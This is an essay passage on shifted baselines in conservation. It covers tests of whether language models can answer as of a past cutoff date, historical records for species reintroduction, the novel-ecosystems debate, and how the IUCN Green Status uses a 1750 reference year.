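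The models in that study are old, and newer ones imitate period style much better, but imitating style is easier than setting aside later knowledge. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could set aside such knowledge when told to assume a cutoff date. In the best method, the model states its cutoff, recalls relevant facts from before that date, and then answers. This raised one Llama model's success rate from 72% to 90% on questions about whether a named event had happened yet.

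Results were worse when later events affected the answer without appearing in the question. On these questions, GPT-4o gave the right answer 50% of the time with a simple instruction and 66% with the new method. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the figure to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later facts. The question of what counts as a large cod is probably closer to these harder ones, because no single event separates the old standard from the new one.

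### Which past to aim for

Even if all the records were complete and the models read them perfectly, people would still have to decide what state of nature to aim for. One view is that history should set the target. *From Historical Archives to Algorithms* argues that old records can guide reintroductions and help set realistic goals, because they distinguish places where a species never lived from places where people removed it. Without them, a conservation agency might judge a valley unsuitable for otters when the real obstacle is a drained pond.

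Even old records can begin after wildlife has declined. In 1845 only 11 of the 119 Bavarian districts reported wolves, and one office dated its last wolf to about 1650. A forester in the Upper Palatinate was already blaming the scarcity of ducks on the draining of ponds. Using 1845 as the target for restoration would therefore leave most of Bavaria without wolves.

The ecologist Richard Hobbs and others argue that some changes have gone too far to reverse at a reasonable cost. They call the results novel ecosystems, which are combinations of species and conditions that have no historical counterpart and persist without human management. In Puerto Rico, for example, introduced African tulip trees spread over abandoned farmland, and native trees later grew beneath them. Clearing such a forest to restore the old one could do more harm than good. Hobbs and his colleagues would judge the new forest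 partly by what it does now, such as holding soil and sheltering native species.

Critics, including the ecologist Carolina Murcia, reply that nobody has shown at what point an ecosystem can no longer be restored. A government could declare a damaged wetland "novel" to avoid paying for its repair. Accepting a change is not in itself a shifted baseline, but if people then stop recording the earlier state, the next generation will not be able to reconsider the decision.

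The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) measures a species' risk of extinction, and one of its main tests is decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. A species that collapsed two centuries ago and has been stable since can therefore count as safe. The IUCN's Green Status of Species, introduced in 2021, instead measures recovery against the range a species had before major human impacts, normally using 1750 as the reference year. A species scores 100% only if it is present, not at risk and playing its full ecological role in every part of that range.

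The baseline date can greatly change a species' score. Suppose a species once lived in ten equally important areas, had vanished from six of them by 1900, and now thrives in three. It scores 30% against a 1750 baseline but would score 75% against 1900. The 1750 date is useful mainly because it stays the same, like the years 1961–1990 in climate monitoring. Many species have no good records from that time, so assessors have to infer their range from later evidence, including surveys like the Bavarian one.

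Green Status assessors separately estimate how far a species could recover within 100 years, given the state of its habitat and what conservation could achieve. The Green Status does not require restoring the species to its 1750 state. A bird whose forest is now a city might score 30% with little prospect of improvement, while another with the same score could regain most of its range.
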